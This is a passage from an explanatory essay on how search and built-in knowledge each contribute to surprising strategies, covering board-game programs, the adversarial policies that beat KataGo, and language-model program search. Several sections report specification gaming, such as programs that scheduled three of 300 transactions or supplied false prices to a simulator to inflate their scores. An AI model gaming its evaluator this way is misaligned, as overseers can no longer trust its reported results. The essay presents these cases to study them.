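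Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. For these agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. When $\delta$ is below one half, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, though the bound on it is looser than for deterministic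 agents.

The result for hidden states surprisingly holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can succeed by moving at random, so it only needs to know which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes also showed that, for deterministic agents, goals with two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model.

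### Why the theorem does not settle what caused box surfing

The extraction procedure gives one policy many different goals. It does not work on the hide-and-seek agents or the CoastRunners boat, because each learned from a fixed reward rule and does not take a goal as input. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals concerning the next step. The boat and the hide-and-seek agents act over longer horizons, so neither theorem determines whether they contain world models.

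A policy for one task can carry some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures this information for an observer who initially considers all environments equally likely. For a broad class of rewards, learning the optimal deterministic policy gives the observer exactly $N\log_2 M$ bits, where $N$ is the number of states and $M$ is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, far too few to describe a complete environment model, which has 1,900 independent probabilities.

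Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that an agent containing an environment model uses it, for example to plan. Random exploration could have set the seekers surfing before they learned that a grabbed box moves with its rider. The discovery would then have led to the prediction. To show that the prediction was instead a cause of the discovery, researchers would have to find it in the network before surfing began, then remove it and see whether surfing took longer to appear.

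Baker and colleagues tested how well their agents' skills carried over to new tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned three of five tasks, including placing boxes at marked sites, faster than untrained networks or agents trained on curiosity. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than an untrained network, even though they had practised building forts in hide-and-seek.

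On the two building tasks, agents from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, also did about as well as agents from later stages. This is weak evidence against the idea that box surfing came from a growing general understanding of boxes, because an agent may have learned more about boxes than these tests show. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks store skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse in further training.

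## Board games, where search and knowledge can be varied separately

Programmers give a chess program the rules, so it doesn't have to learn how a bishop moves in the way the hide-and-seek agents had to learn from experience that a grabbed box moves with its rider. Apart from the opponent's choices, the rules of a board game are an exact model of the environment. They specify every legal action and its result, so there are no undocumented actions to overlook.

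A program can therefore use knowledge to judge how good a position is and to choose which moves to consider. Both uses reduce the number of positions it has to search. Suppose every position offers 30 legal moves. Looking six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means examining $30^6$, or 729 million, positions. If the program judges positions well enough to stop after four plies, it needs to examine only 810,000. If it can instead pick out the five moves worth considering in each position, six plies take only 15,625 positions, and a search of the original size reaches 12 plies. But the program can't play a move it doesn't consider, so if its five moves are the ones a human expert would consider, it will miss the moves that would surprise that expert.

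### Diminishing returns from deeper search

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, start from two extremes. A program with perfect knowledge of a game would need no search, and a program that could search the game exhaustively would need no knowledge. Neither is feasible for an interesting game, so real programs mix the two. Junghanns and Schaeffer revised the graph of this trade-off and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. They used a new measure that they called the "noisy oracle". (In computer science an oracle is a source of correct answers, and noise makes some of the answers wrong.)

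Junghanns and Schaeffer call earlier results from chess misleading. In those results, playing strength appeared to rise linearly with search depth, so a tenth ply would add as much as a fourth. They attribute this apparent pattern to properties of chess and of chess programs.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a chess program that searches one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80% of the possible points. In Othello and checkers, the benefit of an extra ply shrinks as the search gets deeper. They argue that it shrinks in chess too, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer make so many errors that the effect is hidden.

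An invented example shows how errors could hide a decline in the benefit of deeper search. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and the deeper program wins if it avoids at least one mistake that the shallower one makes. If the extra ply corrects 10% of moves, the deeper program wins 98.5% of games. Halving that benefit to 5% of moves only reduces its wins to 87%. If the extra ply corrects just 1% of moves, the deeper program wins 33% of games.

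Search can produce good play with almost no knowledge. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluation of positions with random numbers. The program played at random when it searched one ply ahead, but its strength rose rapidly as it searched deeper.

This is probably partly because searching over random values favors freedom of movement. Suppose the program looks two plies ahead, gives each final position a random value between 0 and 1, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value. With $n$ replies available, the lowest value averages $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.03 for 30 replies and 0.25 for three. The program therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies, and in chess these are often good moves. The programmer did not have to specify that restricting the opponent is useful, because this was implicit in the rules and the search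 extracted it.

Later work on chess found that the value of extra search depends on the knowledge already built into the program. *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2007) confirmed that deeper search brings diminishing returns and found that the amount of built-in knowledge affects when they begin to diminish. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns depended on the quality of each program's evaluation function, the part that scores positions. Search and knowledge therefore interact in chess, as they did in the invented table of unanticipated strategies.

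### An exchange rate for Hex

Since the late 2010s, game programs have mostly learned their judgement by playing against themselves, so researchers can roughly vary a program's knowledge by changing the amount of computing used for training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

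Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search improves on the proposed moves. The network then trains on the stronger play that results. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other and gave each an Elo rating. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, set the top of the scale.

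Every network trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search at play time from 1 to 512 positions. The same snapshot became much stronger with a larger search. Across snapshots, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the play-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

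At that rate, and if the computing per position stays the same, about 200 times more training replaces a 512-position search entirely. A tenfold increase in training reduces total computing if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on playing. Jones had expected search at play time to need much less computing than training. Jones's proposed explanation for the tradeoff is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

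Every training game also used search, so the network's knowledge is largely the result of earlier searches, or "Compiled Search" in the phrase that Lenat and Feigenbaum discussed. Jones's numbers therefore compare search during play with search during training, which is not quite an exchange rate between search and understanding.

Another of Jones's results suggests that training itself resembles search. In the range where more compute helps, a Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. The number of strategies a program has might therefore be proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

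Strength also rose smoothly with compute. Jones had thought a sudden jump might mark a key insight, but found no such jump. The average could still be smooth if networks reached many small insights at different times, and Jones cautions that the smoothness may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

Larger networks do not always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes on four games, always with 300 search steps per move. Because search was fixed, they did not test Jones's exchange rate. Larger networks played better in Connect Four and Pentago. In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size and then fell.

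Neumann and Gros attribute the fall to how often different positions come up in training. Games of checkers and Oware converge on a comparatively small set of endings, so late positions appear unusually often. The largest networks judged these late positions better, though they are unimportant, and judged the more important early positions worse.

In Connect Four, the networks' learned knowledge was most accurate in the most frequent positions, even though a conventional solver took the longest to solve them by search. It was less accurate in rare positions, where surprising moves are likely to lead.

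### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a program is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed the stone on the fifth line from the edge, which Go tradition strongly discourages at that stage. Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37* reports that professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The move therefore counts as a strategy that the commentators did not anticipate.

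Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as combining search with two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games to learn how people play, then improved by playing thousands of games against different versions of itself.

According to Envisioning, AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. Reports of surprising behaviour rarely quantify the surprise. With an estimate this low, imitation of experts cannot explain the choice, so something else in AlphaGo must have outweighed the policy network's estimate.

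A calculation shows how search and a value estimate could do so together. Programs of this family build a search tree one position at a time. A standard rule for choosing which move $a$ to examine next is to take the one with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for it, $n(a)$ is how often the search has examined it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the favourite move has a probability of one half and a strange one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the program starts by assuming that they are equally good. The rule then sends the search to the strange move for the first time after it has examined the favourite about 5,000 times. If the value network rates the resulting position highly, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning.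 If the value network rates it poorly, the move drops out again.

In this example, a program that stops after 1,000 examinations never looks at the strange move, however good its value network is, while a program with a poor value network can search much longer and still reject the move.

The probability of one in 10,000 leaves open how much search and the value network each contributed to move 37. Researchers could test this by returning AlphaGo to the position and having the value network rate every legal move without further lookahead. If the network ranked move 37 first, what AlphaGo had learned in training was enough to find it. If the move came out on top only after AlphaGo had examined many thousands of positions, it also needed search during the game.

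### Weak players that beat KataGo

AlphaGo's policy network learned from strong players, and AlphaGo was itself a strong player. A program that plays Go badly can also find a surprising way to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned through self-play, using more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor).

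Each attacking program, or adversary, started with random weights and trained by playing against a fixed KataGo instead of against itself. The first adversary would have lost almost every game to the full-strength version, so it started against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but Wang and colleagues let them query KataGo's network to predict its replies in their own tree search.

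The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for empty territory that still has enemy stones in it. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

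Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. When they repeated the attack, the new adversary found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. This took more training, but still less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

| Adversary | Version of KataGo | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
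|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | None | 100% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | Original | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. The adversary used only 600, yet KataGo still lost most of its games against it with 10 million steps, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096. KataGo's search simulated every move exactly but evaluated the resulting positions incorrectly, so it failed much as planning with a wrong environment model does.

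KataGo beats professionals, the adversaries beat KataGo, and human amateurs can beat the adversaries, so no single ranking fits all of these players. Elo ratings assume that such cycles do not occur, and Jones lists this assumption as the system's central limitation.

Searching against a fixed opponent was therefore enough to find a winning strategy that KataGo's own training had missed, and it required very little general skill at Go. But the adversary did have a good model of one part of its environment, KataGo itself, because it had access to KataGo's network.

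The early-pass adversary normally predicted KataGo's moves from KataGo's network alone, which is inaccurate when KataGo also searches. Against a KataGo that used eight search steps per move, the adversary won 15% of games with this method and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. The gap suggests how much knowledge of the opponent could matter, but simulating the search also multiplied the adversary's computing by eight. A fair test would give the simpler method eight times as many search steps and measure how much of the gap remained.

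The ring capture depended less on precise predictions. That adversary also predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, yet beat versions that searched thousands of positions. The attack worked without further training against other superhuman Go programs. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. An extensive search had found the weakness, and a person could then exploit it with knowledge and very little search.

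The passing rule worked, and Wang and colleagues checked that the second adversary won no games with the earlier attack. The ring capture was harder to defend against, and they report that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against this attack.

Like Sims, Wang and colleagues expected exploits without knowing which ones. They reasoned that perfect play is out of reach in a game as large as Go, but they chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit. They also cite independent evidence that such weaknesses are common. Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when it did not search and 65% when it used 800 search steps.

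### Measuring surprise when the rules are fixed

Playing strength is a poor measure of surprise. Jones's ratings would be the same if every winning move came from a textbook, and a program can surprise its opponents and still lose. But surprise would be unusually easy to measure in board games, because a network trained on human games can estimate how likely a human would be to play each move, as AlphaGo's did for move 37. Researchers could vary training and search separately, as Jones did, and use the same network to count each program's moves with a probability below, say, one in 1,000. A much stronger program would have to check which of these moves were good, since most would probably be blunders.

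Even this experiment would cover only strategies built from actions the designers had already listed. A Go player can place a stone or pass, and the rules determine what follows. Move 37 and the ring capture were always in the search space, so finding them was exploration in Boden's terms. Players have more to discover in games with hidden rules, and in the computers that run games. The evolved tic-tac-toe player won by making its opponents' programs run out of memory and crash, an outcome that a search tree built from the rules of tic-tac-toe does not include.

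## Program search with random mutation and with language models

A strategy can also be a computer program, and a search can look for it by editing code. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Propose a change to an existing program, or write a new one.
2. Run the result.
3. Score it with the evaluator.
4. Select the programs to keep and build on.

Genetic programming, the evolutionary approach behind GenProg, proposes changes to a program by random mutation, such as swapping one variable for another. In newer systems, a language model reads the current program and writes an edited version. An experimenter can therefore vary how much knowledge goes into the proposed changes while keeping the scoring, selection and rest of the loop the same. The anecdotes from evolutionary computation did not include this comparison.

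A popular test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate program outputs a list of centres and radii. A short script checks for overlaps and adds up the radii, so scoring is exact and takes little compute.

Current systems descend from FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024) and AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025). FunSearch uses a language model to edit short pieces of code. It keeps several separate populations of programs for diversity and shows the model several earlier programs at once so that it can combine them (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*). AlphaEvolve extended the approach to whole codebases. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical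 problems and set new records on about 20%, and that FunSearch went through 2 million programs for one of its mathematical results. These successes therefore combined a language model's knowledge with a great deal of search, and they don't show how much each contributed.

### Repairing a function with five bugs

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, made the first direct comparison of random mutation and language models as proposers of program edits. They took a function that adds up four bits and returns 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and introduced up to five bugs. Four of the possible bugs each replaced an input with a wrong variable, and the fifth changed "remainder after dividing by two" to "remainder after dividing by three". In each trial, the proposer had to fix all the bugs in a single edit.

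The random proposer could only replace individual elements of the program, which gave it the best chance of fixing bugs of this type. Its success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and it repaired none of the five-bug programs in 100,000 trials. The language model repaired some of them. It had 300 million parameters, small even for 2022, and was trained on edits that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was a different type of error from the first four.

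Random mutation did so badly because it had to fix all five bugs at once. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any one bug, it fixes all five in one trial out of 3.2 million, so 100,000 trials have only a 3% chance of producing a success. The language model's knowledge made the model likely to propose the working function, which was also in the random proposer's search space. Knowing about the hatch helped the warehouse robot in the same way.

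This test didn't use selection, which might have helped in a full loop by keeping partial repairs. But partial repairs do little to raise this function's score. If the division is correct but one or more of the four inputs are stuck at fixed values, the function gives the right answer for exactly 8 of the 16 possible input combinations, so the score doesn't improve until the last input is repaired.

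The language model also had the advantage of information that random mutation can't use. Lehman and colleagues gave it the instruction "Fixed bugs", and a comment in the function described what the function should return. They also tested a function for a quadratic formula, with a comment that didn't spell out the formula. The language model did equally well with one bug or two, which suggests that its general knowledge of code was useful too.

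The bug-repair test shows that knowledge can make several coordinated changes likely at once. Inventing a strategy might also require such changes, but the test did not involve inventing one. The experimenters knew the correct program in advance, so it couldn't have surprised them.

Lehman and colleagues then used the language model in a full search loop to design two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs. The search used MAP-Elites, with a grid of 1,728 cells for robots of different heights, widths and masses. The model had seen no programs for such robots in training, but runs from most of the hand-written starting programs nearly filled the grid after about a million edits each. Training the model further on edits that earlier runs had kept greatly improved its performance in the same loop. The extra knowledge had come from search, as Campbell's argument would predict.

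### Simple sampling against elaborate search

Later studies mostly still used a language model to propose programs and varied the search around it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

ShinkaEvolve, the most elaborate method, is an open-source system with dozens of settings that chooses which programs to build on by score and diversity. Independent sampling asks the language model for a program many times and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for more. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

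Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Higher is better in all four of these examples:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
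| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The kissing number is the greatest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve's results show that the simple methods were far from the best known solution to the kissing problem, but the comparison is not fair because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

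Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a lucky or unlucky run could have changed the count. They found a similar pattern on ten programming problems, with every method generating 50 programs. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them.

All three methods used language models with similar knowledge, so comparing them reveals little about how much that knowledge contributed. The results suggest that elaborate ways of choosing which programs to build on added little at this budget. They also measure only how good the solutions were. A new record means nobody had published a better solution, but mathematicians might still have expected the method behind it.

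### Changing the problem instead of the search

Changing how a problem was set up made a bigger difference. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions and could optimise them more easily. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. Search had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the reformulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, almost 20 times as much.

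The reformulation allowed new solutions to be expressed and may also have made good ones easier to find. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Either way, people supplied the understanding behind the reformulation. The language model could propose any program, but it couldn't change the problem that the evaluator scored. Letting it change the problem might lead to useful reformulations, but it would also let the system make the problem easier instead of improving its solution.

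People can also supply knowledge through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total and suggests varying the sizes of the circles, thinking carefully about corners and edges, and using particular optimisation tools. ShinkaEvolve reached the best bound in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three hinted runs would be among the successes 20% of the time.

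On circle packing, Beck and colleagues' method reached the same best score without the expert prompt and starting code. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, removing the starting code made the results substantially worse. They used a different language model for each problem, so the difference could come from the problem, the language model or both. Georgiev and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and, according to Gideoni and colleagues, found that a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

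### A genetic algorithm that outscored a language model

One comparison between random mutation and language models seems to favour random mutation. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues searched for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code uses $n$ physical qubits to store $k$ logical qubits, the protected units of information. Its distance $d$ is the smallest number of qubits on which errors can corrupt that information without being detected. A common measure of quality is

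$$\frac{k d^2}{n}.$$

A well-known code with $n=144$, $k=12$ and $d=12$ has a quality of 12. A code with distance 2 can detect an error on one qubit but can't correct it.

The search evolved programs that generate codes for many different sizes. Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared several proposers on eight sizes. For each size they took the largest $k$ that the proposer had found, and they added up the eight numbers:

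| Proposer | Evaluations | Total $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm editing the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |

The genetic algorithm scored 47% higher than the language model and used far fewer evaluations. It made random edits such as changing a number, copying a block of code or combining blocks from different programs. Its total was 96% of the theoretical maximum of 1,080, which is half the physical qubits at each size, added together.

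But all of the genetic algorithm's codes had a distance of at most 2. The comparison counted only logical qubits, and the algorithm received no feedback about distance, so its score did not favour codes that could correct errors. The score in the language models' campaigns did include an estimate of distance.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues therefore compared quality separately, using verified distances. The language models' programs produced codes with distances of 6 or more and a quality of up to 8, apart from one with a quality of 12 that turned out to be two copies of the well-known 144-qubit code side by side. A simpler genetic algorithm, which edited the codes directly, found codes with distances of 4 to 6 at two sizes where the language models had failed, but these had a quality of at most 4.

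This result is consistent with language models proposing better kinds of change, but the researchers caution against concluding more than that. The proposers differed in their feedback and number of evaluations, and the language models' estimates of distance were often badly wrong. The prompts also contained knowledge about the algebra of these codes. A fairer test would give both proposers accurate distances and the same number of evaluations.

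In the first campaign, the language model produced something close to an insight. It identified that the code with the most logical qubits used two variables separately, and it rewrote its program around that pattern. This raised the score by 40%, the largest gain in the campaign. The researchers say that random edits to the program's structure could not have produced it. But the pattern belonged to a family that mathematicians already knew. Every code from that family in the catalogue had a distance of only 2 or 4, so the higher score did not make the codes much better at correcting errors.

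### High scores for useless programs

Early in the search, the language models settled on another useless type of code. Two polynomials define each code, and making them identical allows a very large $k$ but always gives a distance of 2. The software that estimated distance often overestimated this distance, because it searches at random for small sets of errors that escape detection and can miss the smallest one.

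For one code with 360 physical and 40 logical qubits, the estimated distance was 24 after 150,000 trials and 6 after 1.5 million. The true distance was 2. With a distance of 24, the code would have a quality of 64, more than five times that of the well-known 144-qubit code, but its real quality is about 0.4. Cruz-Benito and colleagues had a filter to catch implausibly large distances, but this code passed it. An exact method finds the true distance in under a second, so they added exact checks to the loop in later campaigns.

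Here the evaluator made the same kind of mistake as the robot's planner that rated the conveyor belt highly. A more knowledgeable proposer doesn't remove this problem, and more search can make it worse. Gideoni and colleagues saw a milder version when they searched for ways to combine several language model calls to answer mathematics competition questions. The tests were small and noisy, so the search often picked a procedure that had merely been lucky. The selected procedures' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, and they did worse than asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

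Language-model searches also find exploits like those in the anecdotes about evolved programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined a task in which programs had to schedule 300 transactions. One program scored about five times as much as the best from independent sampling, but it scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage over independent sampling fell from 406% to 2%. In another task, programs could lower the cost of a data transfer by supplying their own false prices to the simulator.

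These are clear cases of specification gaming. GenProg's empty list shows that random mutation can find such exploits too, so the exploits alone don't show that a language model's knowledge was necessary.

### Edits that go in circles

The knowledge that helps a language model propose sensible changes can also keep it from trying unusual ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a language model to edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, even if it made the program perform worse. This removed selection, so any pattern had to come from the edits themselves.

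The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs each chain of edits visited. They also counted the different program structures, treating two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as left or right.

The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite edited programs in 150 chains, using 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, it visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 edits, whereas random mutation visited about 143 on average. Many of the language model's chains soon settled into short cycles, and one spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

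The number of structures varied widely and unpredictably with the wording of the instruction. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, about as many as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7. The number also depended on the language model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as one structure and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing up to 225.

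In Wiggins's terms, this is a problem with how the creator searches, because the missing programs are all in the search space. A language model may therefore keep generating familiar kinds of program instead of unanticipated strategies, even when the search allows strange ones. Random mutation produces more strange programs, but most of them are probably useless.

The experiment was limited to one small programming language, and Gurkan and colleagues compared the programs' text without testing their behaviour. When comparing language models, they tried each combination of model and instruction only once. In a real search, selection might break the cycles, and many systems already try to break them by keeping a varied archive of programs or rejecting near-copies.

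The quantum-code search may have had the same problem. The language models did badly at two sizes where the simpler genetic algorithm found codes with distances of 4 to 6. Each of these sizes has only one dimension divisible by three, but the first round of tests used only sizes where both dimensions are. The tests may therefore have pushed the search away from programs that worked at the other two sizes.

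### What counts as an equal budget

Whether elaborate search is worthwhile depends partly on how researchers measure the resources it uses. Beck and colleagues argue for a very simple form of selection. Their method, Hill Sampling, uses a language model to generate 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result, and repeats. It has no archive and no specific mechanism for keeping the programs diverse.

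Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling, which edits the best program found so far, with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. Both methods used the same language model and the same number of proposals, so the comparison tested search while holding the model's knowledge fixed. Hill Sampling gave better results on circle packing and Erdős' minimum overlap, but made no significant difference on sums and differences of sets. On circle packing it reached 2.635983, which they describe as a record among published methods. That run took 14 rounds of 512 proposals, and its result beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.005%.

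On sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling reached only 1.1095, whereas independent sampling had reached 1.1237 in experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, who used a different language model. On Erdős' problem, Hill Sampling did slightly better with another language model. A better language model may therefore sometimes matter more than a better way of selecting programs, though only the Erdős comparison kept the search method fixed.

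Comparing methods by their number of proposals can also be unfair. An evolutionary search sends the language model the current program and some earlier ones, while independent sampling sends only a description of the task. Oved and colleagues analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens.

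They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. The table shows how much better the evolutionary methods did than independent sampling, after the removal of exploits:

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
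| Scheduling work for language models | About 0% | About 0% |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept leading to better ones. Sequential sampling had also beaten independent sampling on this problem in the earlier $20 comparison. Oved and colleagues conclude that the task mattered more than the choice of evolutionary method.

The comparison probably understates the value of evolution. It had a limited number of independent samples, so it covered only about the first fifth of the evolutionary search's budget. By then, independent sampling was improving slowly or not at all, while evolution was still improving. The size of evolution's advantage depended on the language model.

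Smith reached a similar result with a different kind of loop, in which a language-model agent follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts a result, writes code, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith then preregistered a test of which parts of the system mattered, comparing ten versions with single attempts by the same language model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the best single attempt. The full system did worse than the single attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version received only the problem, the required format and the previous attempt.

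Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the language model learned in training and do not reason beyond it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that most of the extra steps did not help on this task. Smith used the same language model throughout, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the model's training contributed. A recombination of familiar ideas can also surprise the people who set the task, which Smith's scores don't measure.

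Token counts can't be used to compare a language model with random mutation, which uses no tokens. If running and scoring a program costs almost nothing, random mutation can make far more attempts for the same money. In the example with five bugs and a 1 in 20 chance of fixing each one, 10 million random edits would have about a 96% chance of producing a complete repair. The comparison with 100,000 trials would then reflect the number of attempts more than what random mutation can do on an equal budget. If scoring is slow, as with an exact distance calculation that can take ten minutes per quantum code, the number of evaluations is a better measure, and a proposer that needs fewer attempts can be worth the tokens it uses.

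## Language-model agents in familiar and unfamiliar games

An experimenter can vary how much a language model knows about a game by choosing one that its training text covers well or badly, which is easier than removing knowledge from the model. The internet is full of guides to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games that come with no instructions and are meant to be unlike any existing game. A language-model agent starts Minecraft with much of an environment model already in its weights, but in ARC-AGI-3 it has to build one as it plays.

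### Voyager and the count of distinct items

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that explores Minecraft without a fixed goal. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task slightly beyond what the agent has already done and writes a program to carry it out. The agent runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback from the game. When a second instance of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, the agent saves the program in a library for later use.

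In Minecraft, Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agent designs. GPT-4, the model Voyager used, had good but imperfect knowledge of the game. It once tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after the program failed.

The researchers also ran the same loop with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, writing the programs. The version with GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many distinct items. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4's better coding, so the comparison doesn't show how much its knowledge of Minecraft contributed.

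The agent's loop also affected performance. AutoGPT, an older agent design that the researchers adapted to use GPT-4, needed an average of 135 rounds to make an iron tool, compared with 21 for Voyager. Neither result measures surprise, because Minecraft's developers put every item in the game and players have documented them.

### Learning Minecraft without the text

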